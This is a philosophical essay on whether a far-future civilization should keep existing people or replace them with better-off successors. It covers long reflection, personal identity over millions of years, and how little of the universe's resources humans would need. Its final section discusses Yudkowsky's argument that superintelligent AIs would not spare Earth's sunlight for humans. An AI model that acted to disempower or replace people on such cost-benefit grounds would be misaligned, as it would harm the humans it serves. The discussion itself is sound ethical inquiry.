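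In *on seeing the difference between profound and meaningless radically alien futures*, Kaarel Hänni is more hopeful about change. He wants people's own developing judgment, culture and laws to guide the future, mainly because he expects them to get things right. Research, teaching and friendship could continue for a million years and become very strange, but people would keep track of what was worthwhile in them. But he also expects that if one person reflected for a million years several times over, each time in isolation, each resulting self would find the others' conclusions silly.

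Nesov could use this against him. Either the later selves are right about one another and most long reflections end badly, or they are wrong and long reflection has made them poor judges. Both cases give reason to doubt that developing judgment gets things right.

Hänni could reply with his example of a child who might become a mathematician or a composer. Each adult would dismiss the other's path, but the child had good reason to welcome both. Our present values may similarly allow for many good futures. This seems right about a single lifetime, since the child can already enjoy both math and music. But over a million years, people might take many reasonable steps and end up somewhere they had no reason to welcome. Hänni accepts that an observer could rightly judge that such a world had gone wrong.

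His contrast with alien futures is also weaker than it first appears. Alien AIs could develop by steps that each seemed right to them, and continue projects of their own. Suppose human and alien values both change at random in one-metre steps, and alien values start 100 metres from ours. After *n* steps, human values will typically be √*n* metres from present human values, and alien values will typically be √(100² + *n*) metres from them.

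| Steps | Distance of human values from present human values | Distance of alien values from present human values |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 141 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 |

At first the aliens are ten times as far from present human values as our descendants are. By the end they are only 0.5% further away than our descendants, so someone alive today would have almost no reason to prefer the human future.

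Hänni would deny that human values change at random, since people listen to arguments and correct their mistakes. But aliens might do the same. If such corrections lead towards a moral truth that anyone can find, the aliens' future could be as worthwhile as ours. If they instead help people better understand what humans cared about from the start, the human future will stay closer to present values, as Hänni expects. His contrast between human and alien futures therefore requires human judgment to stay connected to its starting point for a million years, and Nesov fears it will lose that connection.

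### Judging a change by the values it produces

People in a long reflection could change their minds through argument, but advanced technology might also let them change their minds directly. It could then become unclear what people want. If AIs did whatever people wanted, while life among those AIs kept changing what people wanted, the civilization would have no fixed standard to guide it.

Suppose this civilization can choose between two treatments. One makes everyone indifferent to remaining a separate person, and the other makes everyone treasure it. Whichever treatment they have, everyone is glad of it afterwards, so their approval is no reason to choose one over the other.

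The philosopher Russell Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, discusses this problem for radical enhancement, which would give people abilities far beyond what is now humanly possible, such as running like a cheetah. Enhancement on this scale would change people's values, and therefore the standards by which they later judged the decision. He thinks we may have to choose by our current values. Those values include some openness to change, so this is less conservative than it sounds. A couple who decide to have a child, for example, may expect parenthood to change what they care about and welcome that change. Blackford doubts that this openness is enough for something as unprecedented as radical enhancement, and sees some reason to proceed gradually.

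Changing people gradually gives them time to notice mistakes, but they would judge each change with values that earlier changes had altered. A civilization could reduce this problem by leaving some people unchanged and listening to what they thought of the others. The unchanged people might be wrong, but their opinions would not be a product of the changes.

Under another test Carlsmith considers, a method of persuasion is suspect if it could have convinced someone of anything. The two treatments would fail this test if they used the same technology to produce opposite attitudes. The converging future would also fail if its process could have led people to any set of values. Failing the test is a reason to look more closely at a change, but it doesn't prove that the change is bad. Children also come to love whichever family raises them, and few people would give up that love because of how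 it began.

### Acting before reflection is over

Someone who wants to keep people can reply to the dilemma that a long reflection needs people to carry it out. Yudkowsky's condition that people grow up together suggests that the reflection needs many people in contact with one another. If the civilization replaced everyone in its first century, the successors could still reflect, but they might start from different values and reach different conclusions.

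However, machines might be able to do the reflecting. Yudkowsky wanted his AI to predict what people would conclude without waiting for them to conclude it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that each person could run billions of simulated reflections, each covering millions of years. But a simulation detailed enough to be accurate might itself contain people. And if Carlsmith is right that people partly create their values by choosing, a prediction can't create those values for them. Even if reflection needs people, that gives no reason to keep them once it is over, and new generations could take over from old ones while it lasts.

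A better answer is that a civilization can keep people now and replace them later, but cannot replace them now and get them back. Let *p* be the chance that replacing people is a mistake, *L* the loss if it is, and *C* the cost of waiting. If waiting would reveal the mistake, it is better to wait when

*p* × *L* > *C*

(Strictly, waiting costs something only if replacement would have been right, but this makes little difference when *p* is small.)

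In the earlier example, ten billion people have 10 units of well-being a year each, and their successors would have 12. If the civilization has a billion years ahead of it and replacing these people turns out to be a mistake because the successors are not conscious, all the well-being the existing people would have had is lost, so *L* is 10^20 units. Each year of waiting means 2 fewer units per person, or 2 × 10^10 in total.

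| Length of wait | Cost of waiting | Waiting is better if the chance of a mistake is above |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | 2 × 10^14 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 1 million years | 2 × 10^16 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 100 million years | 2 × 10^18 | 1 in 50 |

Anyone starting a long reflection would find it very hard to be confident enough to reject even a million-year wait. The calculation gives existing people no extra weight, so someone who holds the total view should accept it too.

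The same reasoning supports keeping individuals and their differing values for the time being. People who differ can later merge or adopt a single set of values, but after a complete merger or convergence there may be nobody who wants to undo it.

This reasoning no longer supports keeping people if waiting is unlikely to reveal the mistake. If a million-year wait had only a 1% chance of revealing it, waiting would be worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake was above 1 in 50. If nobody could ever know whether artificial creatures are conscious, as Shiller allows, waiting would not help with that question, though it might reveal other mistakes. The case for waiting also weakens as reflection succeeds. If people have examined every objection they can think of after a million years, and the chance that another million would reveal a mistake has fallen to 1 in 10,000, the formula favours replacement.

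Waiting also loses more value when the successors are better. If the resources for one existing person could support a hundred successors at 12 units each, a year's wait would lose 1,190 units per existing person instead of 2. A million-year wait would then be better only if the chance of a mistake was more than one in ten. The civilization would avoid much of this loss if it had room to create successors elsewhere in the meantime.

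Keeping people may also be harder to reverse than the formula assumes. After a million years, they might have enough power to stop anyone from ever replacing them. Their values might also have drifted, leaving them no better at judging the question than people were at the start. And reversing the decision would mean killing people who might still want to live. If existing people have a right not to be killed, this would be as wrong after the reflection as before it, however good the successors were.

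Replacement, on the other hand, could be partly reversible. If the civilization stored enough information to recreate everyone it replaced, a mistake that lasted a thousand years might deprive people of only those thousand years. But someone would have to notice the mistake, and unconscious successors might never look for one. It would also matter whether the recreated people were the original ones or only resembled them.

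A similar doubt applies to people the civilization keeps. After a million years of learning and choosing, Marta may have almost nothing in common with the woman who wanted to live. If she is no longer the same person, the civilization has lost the original Marta by waiting, even though nobody replaced her.

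## Whether a person can survive eons of change

The keeping future gives existing people what the survival claim asks for only if someone like Marta can survive a million years of change.

### Connectedness and continuity

In *Personal Identity*, Parfit (1971) argued that what we care about in survival is mostly a set of psychological links that can be stronger or weaker. He argued that we miss this when we assume, as most of us do, that anyone alive in a million years must either be Marta or be somebody else.

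*Psychological connectedness* consists of direct links, such as those between a memory and the experience remembered, between an intention and the act that carries it out, or between expressions of the same lasting trait at different times. *Psychological continuity* requires only an overlapping chain of such links. At eighty, Marta may remember most of what she did at fifty, and at fifty she may have remembered most of what she did at twenty. Even if she remembers little about being twenty by the time she is eighty, an unbroken chain connects the two ages.

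Each step in the chain must be strong enough. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit required that a person keep, from one day to the next, at least half as many direct psychological connections as nearly all actual people do.

Suppose that 99% of Marta's direct connections last from each year to the next. The share left after *n* years is 0.99ⁿ, which is about 37% after a century and 0.004% after a millennium. The chain never comes close to breaking, because she keeps about 99.997% of her connections from each day to the next.

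| Share lasting each year | Left after 100 years | After 1,000 | After 10,000 | After a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically none | Practically none |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | Practically none |
| 99.9999% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

To keep 37% of her connections for a million years, Marta could lose only one in a million each year.

Real connections fade at different rates. People retell some stories for decades, and some traits last a lifetime. If Marta could protect a tenth of her connections permanently while the rest faded at 1% a year, she would have 43% left after a century and about 10% after a millennium and from then on. So a very long life need not erase the person who began it if some of her connections are permanent.

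Parfit imagined beings with everlasting bodies whose memories, plans and characters change as ours do. Their continuity gives them a reason to call themselves immortal, but he thought they would do better to speak of successive selves, because "I" would otherwise convey very little. If one of them said "I spent a century at sea", a listener could not assume that the speaker remembered any of it. After a marked change, the speaker might say instead that an earlier self had gone to sea. Parfit thought we could choose where to draw the line between selves, and that once we know how strong the links between the sailor and the speaker are, there is no further fact about whether they are one person.

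Parfit supported the idea that survival can be a matter of degree with a case in which two people fuse into one. The resulting person can remember both lives, but some of the two people's traits conflict and are lost. Because of that loss, this is not clearly survival, but Parfit observed that only "the very self-satisfied" would regard losing some of their characteristics as death. If neither "survival" nor "death" is clearly the right description, what matters in survival can be partly present.

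Parfit also suggested that connectedness matters more than continuity, though he admitted he had not fully argued for this in humans. His best evidence came from imaginary creatures that reproduce by dividing. The first creature is as closely connected to its immediate offspring as we are to ourselves tomorrow, but no more connected to a remote descendant than we are to a great-great-grandson. Marta's distant future self would be like that remote descendant, except that she would still have Marta's name and perhaps her body.

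### Lewis on Methuselah

The philosopher David Lewis agreed with Parfit about which links matter, but he wanted to keep the common-sense view that what matters is being the same person. In *Survival and Identity*, he defines a person as a series of brief stages, such as Marta this morning and Marta this afternoon. Each stage must have the right psychological relation to every other, and the series must be complete, meaning that no other stage could be added without breaking that rule.

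Lewis tested this theory on the biblical Methuselah, who lived for 969 years. In Lewis's version, new memories crowd out old ones, and the opinions Methuselah held at 90 have almost vanished by 220. To make the case definite, he supposed that two stages have the right relation only if they are at most 137 years apart. The number is arbitrary, but any limit shorter than 969 years would raise the same difficulty.

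With this limit, every 137-year stretch of Methuselah's life is a complete person, and his whole life is not the life of one person. Seven such people would fit into it end to end, with ten years left over. But the stretches can also overlap. One person lives from Methuselah's 100th birthday to his 237th, another starts and ends a day later, and infinitely many more start at moments in between. This means that infinitely many people are in Methuselah's room when he spends his 300th birthday there by himself.

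Lewis reduced the oddity by changing how we count people. Two roads may share tarmac for a mile, and someone who crosses that stretch crosses one road. Similarly, people who share all their stages on a given day count as one person that day, so there is one man in the room.

*Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) argues that this way of counting does not rescue Lewis's view, which leads to further absurdities. One difficulty is that, on his theory, somebody's life ends at every moment of Methuselah's middle age. If each ending were as bad as an ordinary death, even an uneventful afternoon would be as bad as a great many deaths. It seems much more likely that a person can end in Lewis's sense without this being terrible, because someone with nearly all the same memories and plans carries on.

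Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, compares people to trains to explain how a whole relates to its parts, but the comparison also suggests a different view of Methuselah. The first and last carriages of a long train don't touch, but they belong to the same train because a chain of couplings joins them. If people were like trains in this respect, continuity would be enough to make Methuselah one person throughout his life.

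### Caring less about a distant self

Even if Marta remains the same person for a million years, her distant future may matter less to her now. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* (1976), Parfit considered people who care less about their later years because few of their present hopes, loves and ideals will survive until then. Others call this irrational because those years are just as much a part of their own future. Parfit replied that it cannot be irrational to care less where the links that matter are weaker, because those links have degrees, while being the same person is all-or-nothing.

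He granted that saving for old age is still in a person's self-interest, because self-interest gives equal weight to every part of a life. But he doubted that self-interest should be so central to deciding what to do.

Jeff McMahan developed a similar idea in *The Ethics of Killing* (2002). He thinks a person continues to exist as long as enough of the brain that produces their consciousness keeps working, so even someone who lost every memory could survive. But how much reason a person has to care about a future, for their own sake, depends partly on the strength of their psychological links to it. McMahan calls this their *time-relative interest*. The idea helps explain why most people think the death of a twenty-year-old is worse than the death of a newborn, who loses more years but has hardly any psychological links to them.

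McMahan gives the example of a young man with a disease that will kill him in five years. A treatment would cure him but erase all his memories and radically change his personality. Patients who have it go on to live long and happy lives, with very different desires and values. McMahan expects that most people would at least doubt that taking it is wise. This doubt is hard to explain if all that matters is that the patient survives and is happy.

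The effect on very long lives is large. In the earlier example, Marta would have 10 units of well-being a year, or ten million units over a million years. If 99% of her connections last from each year to the next, and each year counts in proportion to the connections that remain, that future is worth only 1,000 units to her now. This equals a century at full weight, and the total would never be higher, however long she lived.

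This also lowers Bostrom's 97% limit on the risk that existing people should accept to launch superintelligence. With a discount of 1% a year for weakening connections, the 40 years they would have without superintelligence count for about 29, and the 1,400 years after a successful launch count for about 93. The highest acceptable risk is then 1 − 29/93, or about 69%. That is still very high, but people would have much less to gain from the gamble because few of their present concerns will last into that future.

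The 1,000 units are only what Marta has at stake today, so they don't show that replacing her would be no great loss. In 500 years she will have just as much at stake in the years after that, and so will whoever goes by her name in 500,000 years. The discount gives Marta a reason today not to sacrifice everything for a remote future, but killing her in any later century would be no less serious for the woman alive then. Parfit made a related point about a boy who starts smoking because he does not identify with his older self, who may suffer for it. If that older self is in some ways like another person, the boy has a moral reason not to harm him.

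### Williams's two conditions

Bernard Williams doubted that anyone could have good reason to want to live forever. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), he discussed a character in a Karel Čapek play who has spent three hundred years at the age of 42 because she took an elixir of life. She has become bored, cold and indifferent, and finally refuses to take more.

Williams started from what he called *categorical desires*, which give a person a reason to go on living. Someone with toothache wants a dentist if she is going to be alive tomorrow, but that is no reason to be alive tomorrow. A composer who wants to finish an opera does have such a reason. Williams then set two conditions for a very long future to be worth wanting:

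- The person who lives that future must clearly be me.
- The life must be suitably related to the aims I have now in wanting to survive.

He thought an endless life would fail whether or not the woman's character changed. If it stays fixed, everything that could mean something to her will eventually have happened, and she will be bored. If it keeps changing so that new things interest her, her later life may have nothing to do with what made her want to live on.

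John Martin Fischer, who defends the value of immortality, replies that some pleasures don't wear out. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove that she can has no need to do it again, but people can keep enjoying music, good meals and the company of friends, at least if they leave some time between. An endless life could also be worth living despite stretches of boredom, as ordinary lives are.

Others point out that a fixed character doesn't need a fixed set of interests. A curious woman can study beetles for a century and then take up mathematics out of the same curiosity. If part of what she wants now is to find things out, her later studies are related to her present aims. This seems a good answer for people like her, but some people have one great project and would not want another. Whether a very long life becomes tedious therefore probably depends on the person.

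Jeremy Wisnewski suggests that old desires may also revive after they have faded. A woman who has forgotten a novel can enjoy it again as if it were new. But avoiding boredom this way means losing the links that Parfit thought mattered. If Marta stays interested in life for a million years by forgetting almost everything she has done, she meets Williams's second condition only in the sense that someone with similar tastes will be enjoying herself.

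Williams's argument is about living forever, and living for a long time requires less. Marta can meet both conditions for the next two hundred years, then consider whether she still does. She needs a reason to keep living at each point, but she doesn't need one today for wanting to be alive in the year 1,000,000.

### Whether new values make a new person

A person's values may matter more to identity than memory, which is where most discussions start. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) imagined a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will one day inherit vast estates. He means to give the land to the peasants but fears that his ideals will fade. So he signs a document giving it away, which only his wife can revoke, and asks her to promise never to do so, even if he begs her. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she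 should think that he no longer exists.

Years later a middle-aged landowner asks her to release him. He remembers the conversation and every other detail of the young man's life. If she thinks the man she made the promise to is gone, nobody is left who can release her from it. Many of us can understand why she would feel this, though few would treat the young man as having died.

Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols tested such reactions in five experiments in *The Essential Moral Self* (2014). In one, people read about a man who lost one mental faculty after a brain operation, such as the ability to recognise objects, the memory of his past, or his moral conscience. They then judged whether he was still the same person. In other experiments, people considered a pill that would alter one part of someone's mind, or how an old friend might have changed after decades apart.

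Moral traits ranked as the most important part of identity. Memory was also fairly important, especially memory of emotional and personal events, while perception and basic mental skills mattered about as little as physical features.

In *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), the same researchers looked at real cases, surveying 248 people who had a family member with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease, or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Relatives reported the greatest change in who the patient was for frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour, and the least for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly affects movement. Moral damage was the main reason patients seemed to be different people, and memory loss made no measurable difference.

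Kevin Tobia found that the direction of the change also matters. In *Personal Identity and the Phineas Gage Effect* (2015), some people read about a kind man who became cruel after a brain injury, and others read about a cruel man who became kind. Those who read about the man who became cruel were more inclined to say that he was a different person after the injury. If identity depended only on how much someone's character had changed, equal changes in opposite directions should have had the same effect.

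More fundamentally, these answers may not have been about survival at all. A man who says his sister is a different person since she stopped drinking does not mean that she no longer exists. John Schwenkler and colleagues (2021), in *One: But Not the Same*, repeated two of the experiments but looked at how people used names and pronouns to follow someone through the story. They found no evidence that losing his conscience rather than his memories, or becoming worse rather than better, affected whether people thought of the man in the story as the same individual.

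This seems a strong reason not to say that ordinary people believe a change of values kills anyone, but it doesn't settle how much such a change matters. If Parfit is right, we care about how many of the links remain, so a loss can be serious even though the same individual is still there. The wife of a man with frontotemporal dementia may be sure that he is her husband and also feel that she has lost him.

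Tobia's result suggests that people who share the ideal of the converging future would tend to think that everyone had survived, because they would see each change as an improvement, while people who dislike that ideal would tend to think that no one had. Neither reaction is good evidence of whether anyone survived, because it depends on whether the observer approves of the outcome.

### Freezing or growing

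If change threatens survival, the safest way to keep Marta would be to stop her changing. The civilization could give her perfect health and keep her memories, beliefs and character exactly as they are today. She would keep all her psychological connections to her present self for a million years, but she could not learn a language or recover from grief. If she could form no new memories either, she would live the same few hours over and over, like a patient with severe amnesia.

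Freezing her as she is would be a strange way to honour her wish to live, because most of what people hope to do with more time involves change. It would also take away her freedom to revise her own values, which the own-values claim includes. But if she keeps growing, she may eventually lose everything she began with. There are several possible solutions.

One answer is that continuity is enough. Marta could then change without limit, as long as each day connects with the one before. But a chain of small changes could gradually give her the memories and character of her neighbour, until nobody could tell the two apart. Parfit also described beings who merge every autumn and separate every spring. After enough years, an unbroken chain would connect everyone in the early population to everyone in the later one. If continuity were enough, each early being would have survived as the entire later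 population.

The converging future also preserves continuity, since nobody's life is interrupted. Someone who thinks continuity is enough for survival should therefore accept that existing people survive in that future, and object only that those people have lost their own values.

Another possible solution is for Marta to change slowly and by choice. Changing slowly only delays the loss. If she lost 0.01% of her connections a year instead of 1%, she would fall to 0.004% in 100,000 years rather than 1,000. Choice helps more, because carrying out an intention is one of the direct links. If Marta decides at 100 to become a physicist and does so by 130, her new life connects her to her old one even as it replaces some of her habits. But this link ends when she completes the plan. She will then make new plans, and after enough of them nothing she does will carry out an intention she has today.

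Bostrom is optimistic about this kind of growth. In *Why I Want to Be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* (2008), he defines a posthuman as someone whose health, intellect or emotional life goes far beyond what any present human can reach without new technology. He imagines a person who slowly acquires such capacities and at 170 is stronger than ever, with a richer appreciation of music and deeper friendships. He argues that becoming posthuman could be very good for most people, and that they could remain themselves. This would be more likely if the changes added abilities without removing old ones, happened gradually and by free choice, and left the person with her memories, many of her basic desires and most of her relationships.

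The online essay *Might wireheaders turn into paperclippers?* takes a much darker view. It defines identity by similarity to one's present self. The author imagines turning into Mike, a middle-aged farmer in Iowa, and thinks that losing all trace of the old self would be almost as bad as death, even though Mike is happy. The author accepts that self-improvement is worth some change, but worries enough about "small deaths" to avoid drugs that alter the mind for a long time.

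Becoming Mike is a poor model for most growth, because Mike's life doesn't develop out of anything the author cares about. A violinist who has forgotten her first clumsy lessons has lost some connections to the child who took them, but the child wanted to become a violinist and would be delighted. People seem to mind losing a trait much less if they were hoping to outgrow it. So counting connections probably overstates the loss when someone grows towards the person she wants to be. Over a million years, though, Marta's later selves will have hopes of their own and could grow into someone the first Marta would find as alien as Mike.

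Bostrom's condition that growth should add without removing is more promising. Suppose Marta's mind expands so that she never forgets her first hundred years. After a million years she still has all of those memories, but they cover only 0.01% of the years she remembers. Whether the original Marta survives seems to depend on how many of those early memories she keeps, not on their share of the total, since we would not say that a child had disappeared because the adult had learned so much else.

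This works better for memories than for values. Parfit noted that if a lover of Palladio's architecture merged with a lover of Giotto's paintings, the resulting person could enjoy both, but if a lifelong Labour voter merged with a lifelong Conservative voter, the result might be a floating voter. Growth has the same limit. Marta can add a love of chess to her love of gardening, but she cannot keep her conviction that animals matter if she comes to believe that they don't. She could protect a few values she regards as essential, but she would have to be fairly confident, early in a very long life, that those values were right.

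The remaining option is to keep an earlier version of Marta as well as the one who grows. Lewis discussed a story in which people regularly record their minds, and if someone dies in an accident, a new body receives the latest recording. He treated the recording as the point where one person divides into two, one of whom dies in the accident while the other wakes up later. Before they divide, the two share every thought, so neither can want survival only for itself. They can want both to survive or at least one to survive, and the recording satisfies only the second wish.

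Parfit went further in *On "The importance of self-identity"* (1971), arguing that a kind of resurrection without the original body should count as just as good as survival. For *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues surveyed 22 people who work on preserving human bodies and brains in the hope of later revival. Of the 21 who answered a question about evidence, 17 said that being able to trace the connections between brain cells would convince them that the information critical to identity had survived. But the group was divided over whether running a copy of a preserved brain on a computer would bring the person back.

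Even if a recording preserves Marta, whoever wakes from it will begin to change, so the same dilemma returns. Suppose the civilization wakes a new Marta from the original recording every fifty years. If each Marta kept 99% of her connections each year, she would still have about 61% when the next one woke, so somebody would always be strongly connected to the woman who first wanted to live. Over a million years, the civilization would wake 20,000 Martas. If each died when the next one woke, it would be ending thousands of lives that the women might want to continue, to keep one character in existence. If they all lived on, it would need room for 20,000 women, all but the newest of whom would be growing away from the original.

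## What keeping people would cost

Twenty thousand Martas would need room and energy, and even one would need them for a million years. Most of the examples have assumed that existing people and their successors compete for the same resources, which is why the total view favours replacement. But a woman who owns a hundred houses can let an old friend stay in one, even if a stranger would enjoy it more, because she has ninety-nine others for strangers. Likewise, keeping existing people could be right even if it isn't the best use of resources, as long as it takes very little of what a civilization has.

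### Energy, stars and galaxies

A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts. Yudkowsky uses these figures in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, so human bodies need about 2 parts in 10^15 of its output. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10^10 of that output, over 200,000 times as much as human bodies need.

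A civilization that spread beyond the solar system would have far more. In *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, Nesov counts about 4 billion reachable galaxies, a fifth of the number that Moorhouse and MacAskill use. The table uses the lower count and an assumed 100 billion Sun-like stars per galaxy.

| What people keep | Share of the Sun's output | Share of all reachable starlight |
|---|---|---|
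| Energy for eight billion bodies | 2 × 10^-15 | 5 × 10^-36 |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 4.5 × 10^-10 | 1 × 10^-30 |
| The whole Sun | 1 | 2.5 × 10^-21 |
| The Milky Way | – | 2.5 × 10^-10 |

The first row is too low for any real population, because people also need energy for farms, homes and machines. But even if each person used a million times as much energy, eight billion people would need only about two billionths of the Sun's output.

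A more serious omission is the value of the Sun's mass, as opposed to its light. *On eating the sun* explains that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, which a builder of enormous computers would want to use. Keeping the Earth in ordinary sunlight would then mean giving up the use of the whole Sun. Running people as software would take far fewer resources, as a commenter on *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* observes. However, a commenter on *on eating the sun* expects that most people would want to stay on Earth in their physical bodies, and it is uncertain whether someone would survive being turned into software.

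Delaying space settlement could lead to an even larger loss. A reply under Nesov's essay estimates that the expansion of the universe carries a galaxy out of reach every few years. Suppose it is one every three years, and that sparing the Earth delays settlement by one year. The expected loss is then a third of a galaxy, or about 8 × 10^-11 of the total (less than one part in ten billion). That is still about 7 × 10^19 times the loss from leaving the Earth its sunlight. Keeping people on Earth would therefore cause the largest loss at the beginning, when a civilization has little industry anywhere else.

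### Minds that need less

However small the human share is, other beings might get more from it. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, define a *super-beneficiary* as a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The idea goes back to Nozick, who imagined a "utility monster" that gains enormously more from each sacrifice than other people lose. Shulman and Bostrom think that conscious minds in computers could have this kind of advantage for several reasons:

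- *Cost of living*: they would not need physical housing or transport, and their hardware could become much cheaper to run than a human body.
- *Speed*: a mind on fast hardware might live through thousands of years of experience in one calendar year.
- *Pleasure*: boredom and tolerance limit human enjoyment. Evolution may also have made our worst pains stronger than our best pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance to reproduce, while no single meal does as much good. Designers could remove these limits.
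- *Preferences*: a mind could have wishes that are very easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist.
- *Size*: it would be a coincidence if human-sized minds were the most efficient, so much larger or smaller ones may do better.
- *Numbers*: software is quick to copy, so digital minds could soon vastly outnumber humans.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects to including population size on this list. A large population can have more total well-being even if none of its members is especially good at producing it. Someone who doubts that many people's claims add up to one stronger claim might give way to a single being with an enormous need, but not to a crowd of beings no needier than herself.

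Shulman and Bostrom consider a case where the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. At this rate, the energy for eight billion human bodies could support 960 billion digital minds. If their lives would be as good as ours, then on the total view their absence would be an immense loss, even though the energy is a negligible part of the Sun's output.

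Once these minds exist, humans can no longer claim priority as existing people, because the minds are existing people too. Shulman and Bostrom say a simple utilitarian would then want humans to hand over everything and die out, unless humans were still useful. The philosopher Nicholas Agar has argued that this gives humans a reason not to create such minds.

### A very unequal split

Shulman and Bostrom compare giving humans everything, giving super-beneficiaries everything, and a compromise they propose, which gives humans 0.01% and super-beneficiaries the rest.

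| Policy | Value on the total view | Value to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Humans get 100% | Very low | 100% |
| Super-beneficiaries get 100% | 100% | None |
| Humans get 0.01%, super-beneficiaries the rest | About 99.99% | Perhaps over 90% |

The 99.99% figure is correct if well-being rises in proportion to resources. The other figure depends on how quickly people run out of things to want. 0.01% of 4 billion galaxies is 400,000 galaxies, or about five million stars for each person now alive. Someone who wants a long and comfortable life would hardly notice having 10,000 times as much.

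Having only 0.01% of the reachable starlight would matter more to people with larger ambitions. Suppose every tenfold increase in resources is equally good for humanity, which now uses about 2 × 10^13 watts. Having all the starlight would amount to about 34 such increases, and having 0.01% of it to about 30, so the compromise would be about 88% as good for humans as having everything, slightly less than Shulman and Bostrom suggest. But for someone who values each additional galaxy as much as the first, it would be only 0.01% as good.

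Supporters of the total view may still resent losing 400,000 galaxies. They should accept the loss if trying to take everything would carry more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of ending with nothing, for instance because humans would fight. Without that risk, their only reason to give up the galaxies would be moral doubt. Shulman and Bostrom think people who are uncertain about population ethics should plausibly set aside something for existing humans, even if they believe super-beneficiaries would probably make better use of it.

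The compromise also has to last. If every mind received the same basic income and digital minds multiplied quickly, each payment would fall below what a human needs to live. Digital minds would also outvote humans and could change property rules. Shulman and Bostrom suggest limits on copying. They imagine that anyone could turn garden waste into a baby every few minutes. People would then presumably limit births, perhaps by requiring parents to set aside enough money for each child in advance.

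They also suggest creating a majority of digital minds who want to uphold the agreement. They recognise that designing someone's preferences to secure their consent might be wrong, as engineering children to obey their parents might be. They reply that programmers have to give a new mind some preferences anyway, and could choose ones that fit easily with its other aims. Even so, humans would keep their own freedom to change by fixing part of what everyone else values. The new minds would be in much the same position as the young birds in C. S. Lewis's comparison.

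The 0.01% also leaves out the resources needed to keep people created later. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to be deleted under economic pressure as soon as newer ones can make better use of the hardware. If those minds are people, each has the same claim to go on living as Marta. A civilization that honoured this claim would eventually fill all its hardware and have no room for anyone new. So it may take few resources to keep the first eight billion people but a great many to keep everyone who ever lives.

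### Staying alive and growing

Keeping even the first eight billion people would take few resources only if their needs stayed low. If people stopped dying and the population grew by 1% a year, after about 1,200 years their bodies would need as much energy as all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and after about 3,400 years they would need the Sun's entire output.

People might also want larger minds. Nesov points out that a given amount of matter can do only so much computing, and that signals would take years to cross a mind spread over several stars. People with a small share of the universe could therefore never grow to match the strongest minds in it.

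Nesov argues that a small share would also limit how long people last. Long after the stars have burned out, everyone will depend on what they have stored, and those with less will have to shrink or stop sooner. If people could save all the energy the Sun gives off in ten billion years, it would run eight billion human bodies for about 5 × 10^24 years. If each person grew to use a trillion times as much energy, the same supply would last about five trillion years.

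Nesov thinks it would be a serious loss for people to live well but never be able to grow beyond a small share. Some limit is unavoidable, though, since even if humans had every reachable star and divided them equally, each person now alive would get about half a galaxy. With the 0.01% share, a person's stored energy would last only a ten-thousandth as long at the same rate of use. That would still be an extraordinary gift to someone who mainly wants not to die, but it may rule out what matters most to someone who wants to understand everything that any mind can understand.

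This limit matters less if people can become more efficient. Shulman and Bostrom note that enhanced humans, or humans running on computers, might share some of the advantages of digital minds. A person who moved to faster hardware and survived the change could experience more in the same number of years. On the total view, there would then be less reason to replace her.

The human share would also have to be divided among humans. The essay *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality* objects to a future in which today's distribution of wealth turns into permanent ownership of galaxies, leaving an underclass that is rich by 2026 standards but stays at the bottom forever. The objection is especially strong if nobody dies. Large fortunes now usually pass to heirs who may divide or waste them, but an owner who never died could keep hers for a billion years. How far someone could grow might then depend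 on how much money she had in 2026.

### Whether being cheap is enough

Even if keeping people took very few resources, it might not happen, because those who control the resources might not want to do it. In his essay, Yudkowsky argues against the idea that superintelligent AIs would leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. An AI that used the Sun's whole output would give up about 4.5 parts in 10^10 of it by leaving the Earth its sunlight. The same share of $170 billion, Yudkowsky's figure for Bernard Arnault's fortune, is $77. Arnault could easily spare $77, but that doesn't mean he will send it to a stranger.

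Yudkowsky adds that people could not count on buying the sunlight. An AI would sell it only if people could offer something that was worth more to the AI than the sunlight and that it couldn't get more cheaply elsewhere. Horses could still work after cars appeared, but their work was not always worth the price of their hay.

Eliezer Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on caring only about humans. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares say that they hold "broad cosmopolitan values" and expect AIs not to fulfil them ("Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?").

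Several commenters on *asis will not leave just a little sunlight for earth*, another copy of the essay, think the comparison with Arnault is unfair. One imagines a founder whose company earned $77 a year before Arnault took it over and turned it into a giant. If she asked to keep her $77 as a pension to avoid starving, he would probably agree. Humans would similarly be asking to keep what they already have. Another commenter estimates that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity. That is about 0.06% of $170 billion, over a million times the Earth's share of the Sun's light.

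A critic in the same discussion replies that humans are not special, and that if a superintelligence spared the Earth for its human predecessors, every earlier generation of machines would want an Earth too. But even 22 million Earths would use only 1% of the Sun's output.

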